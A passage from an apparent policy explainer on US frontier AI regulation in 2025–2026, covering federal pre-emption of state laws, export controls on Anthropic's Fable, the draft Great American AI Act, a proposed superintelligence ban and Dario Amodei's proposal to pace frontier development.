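None of these triggers would cover the flaw hunter from the EU example if its maker spent less than $1 billion on research. California counts the compute a company itself used to train a model, so someone who lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model does not become a frontier developer.

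### Washington moves from deregulation to release controls

For most of 2025, federal policy on AI aimed mainly to stop states from regulating it. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an order that threatened to withhold federal funds from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. On 1 June the White House issued an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The next day, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

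Federal testing of new models remained technically voluntary, but the government soon restricted a model anyway by imposing export controls on Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials, who had assured the company that the model was safe. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". It says the government relied on verbal evidence and that there was no report of an expert-led evaluation. Fable later returned to the market.

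Cato opposes heavy regulation, but supporters of licensing also have reason to share this complaint. Under a licensing law, developers would know which models needed approval and what tests they had to pass. In the Fable case, the government controlled one model's release without a threshold that other companies could check their own models against. Officials could act quickly, which matters when the danger is new, but they could also be wrong or favour some companies, and outsiders would find it hard to detect either.

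The most developed proposal in Congress is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. Dunne describes it as a federal version of the three states' template, with product-safety rules added. Large developers would report their safeguards and incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would license independent organisations to audit them, and a model would need an outside assessment before it reached the market. The EU, by contrast, lets providers of most high-risk systems assess themselves.

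The draft, which nobody has formally introduced, would also override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework so far for frontier safety but thinks the override would make it harmful on balance. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill would also override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the National Law Review.

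Under these clauses, the choice of trigger also affects whether a state law survives. A state law on hiring decisions could well survive the Great American AI Act because it regulates a use, while SB 53 would probably be overridden. States might then rewrite their safety rules as rules about products, even where the danger is in the model. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework* that any federal framework must override state laws, because differing state laws are costly and confusing. That cost is easier to see for rules on uses than for the three frontier laws, which share most of their definitions.

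Other proposals would apply earlier, during training. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection about incentives applies to a ban triggered by traits, since a developer that tested thoroughly for them would be the most likely to find that its model was illegal. Inspectors with their own access to the model would reduce this problem.

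Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a narrower proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories, and the government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period would restrict a use that takes place entirely inside the developer, and whether it applied would depend on the model's capability. Anthropic would have to wait too, but the rule would also slow any rival trying to overtake it.

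Any of these bills would have to get past a president who prefers light regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026), Londono expects members of the Congress that meets in January 2027 to want stricter rules, and sees the threat of a veto as a chance for a modest compromise.
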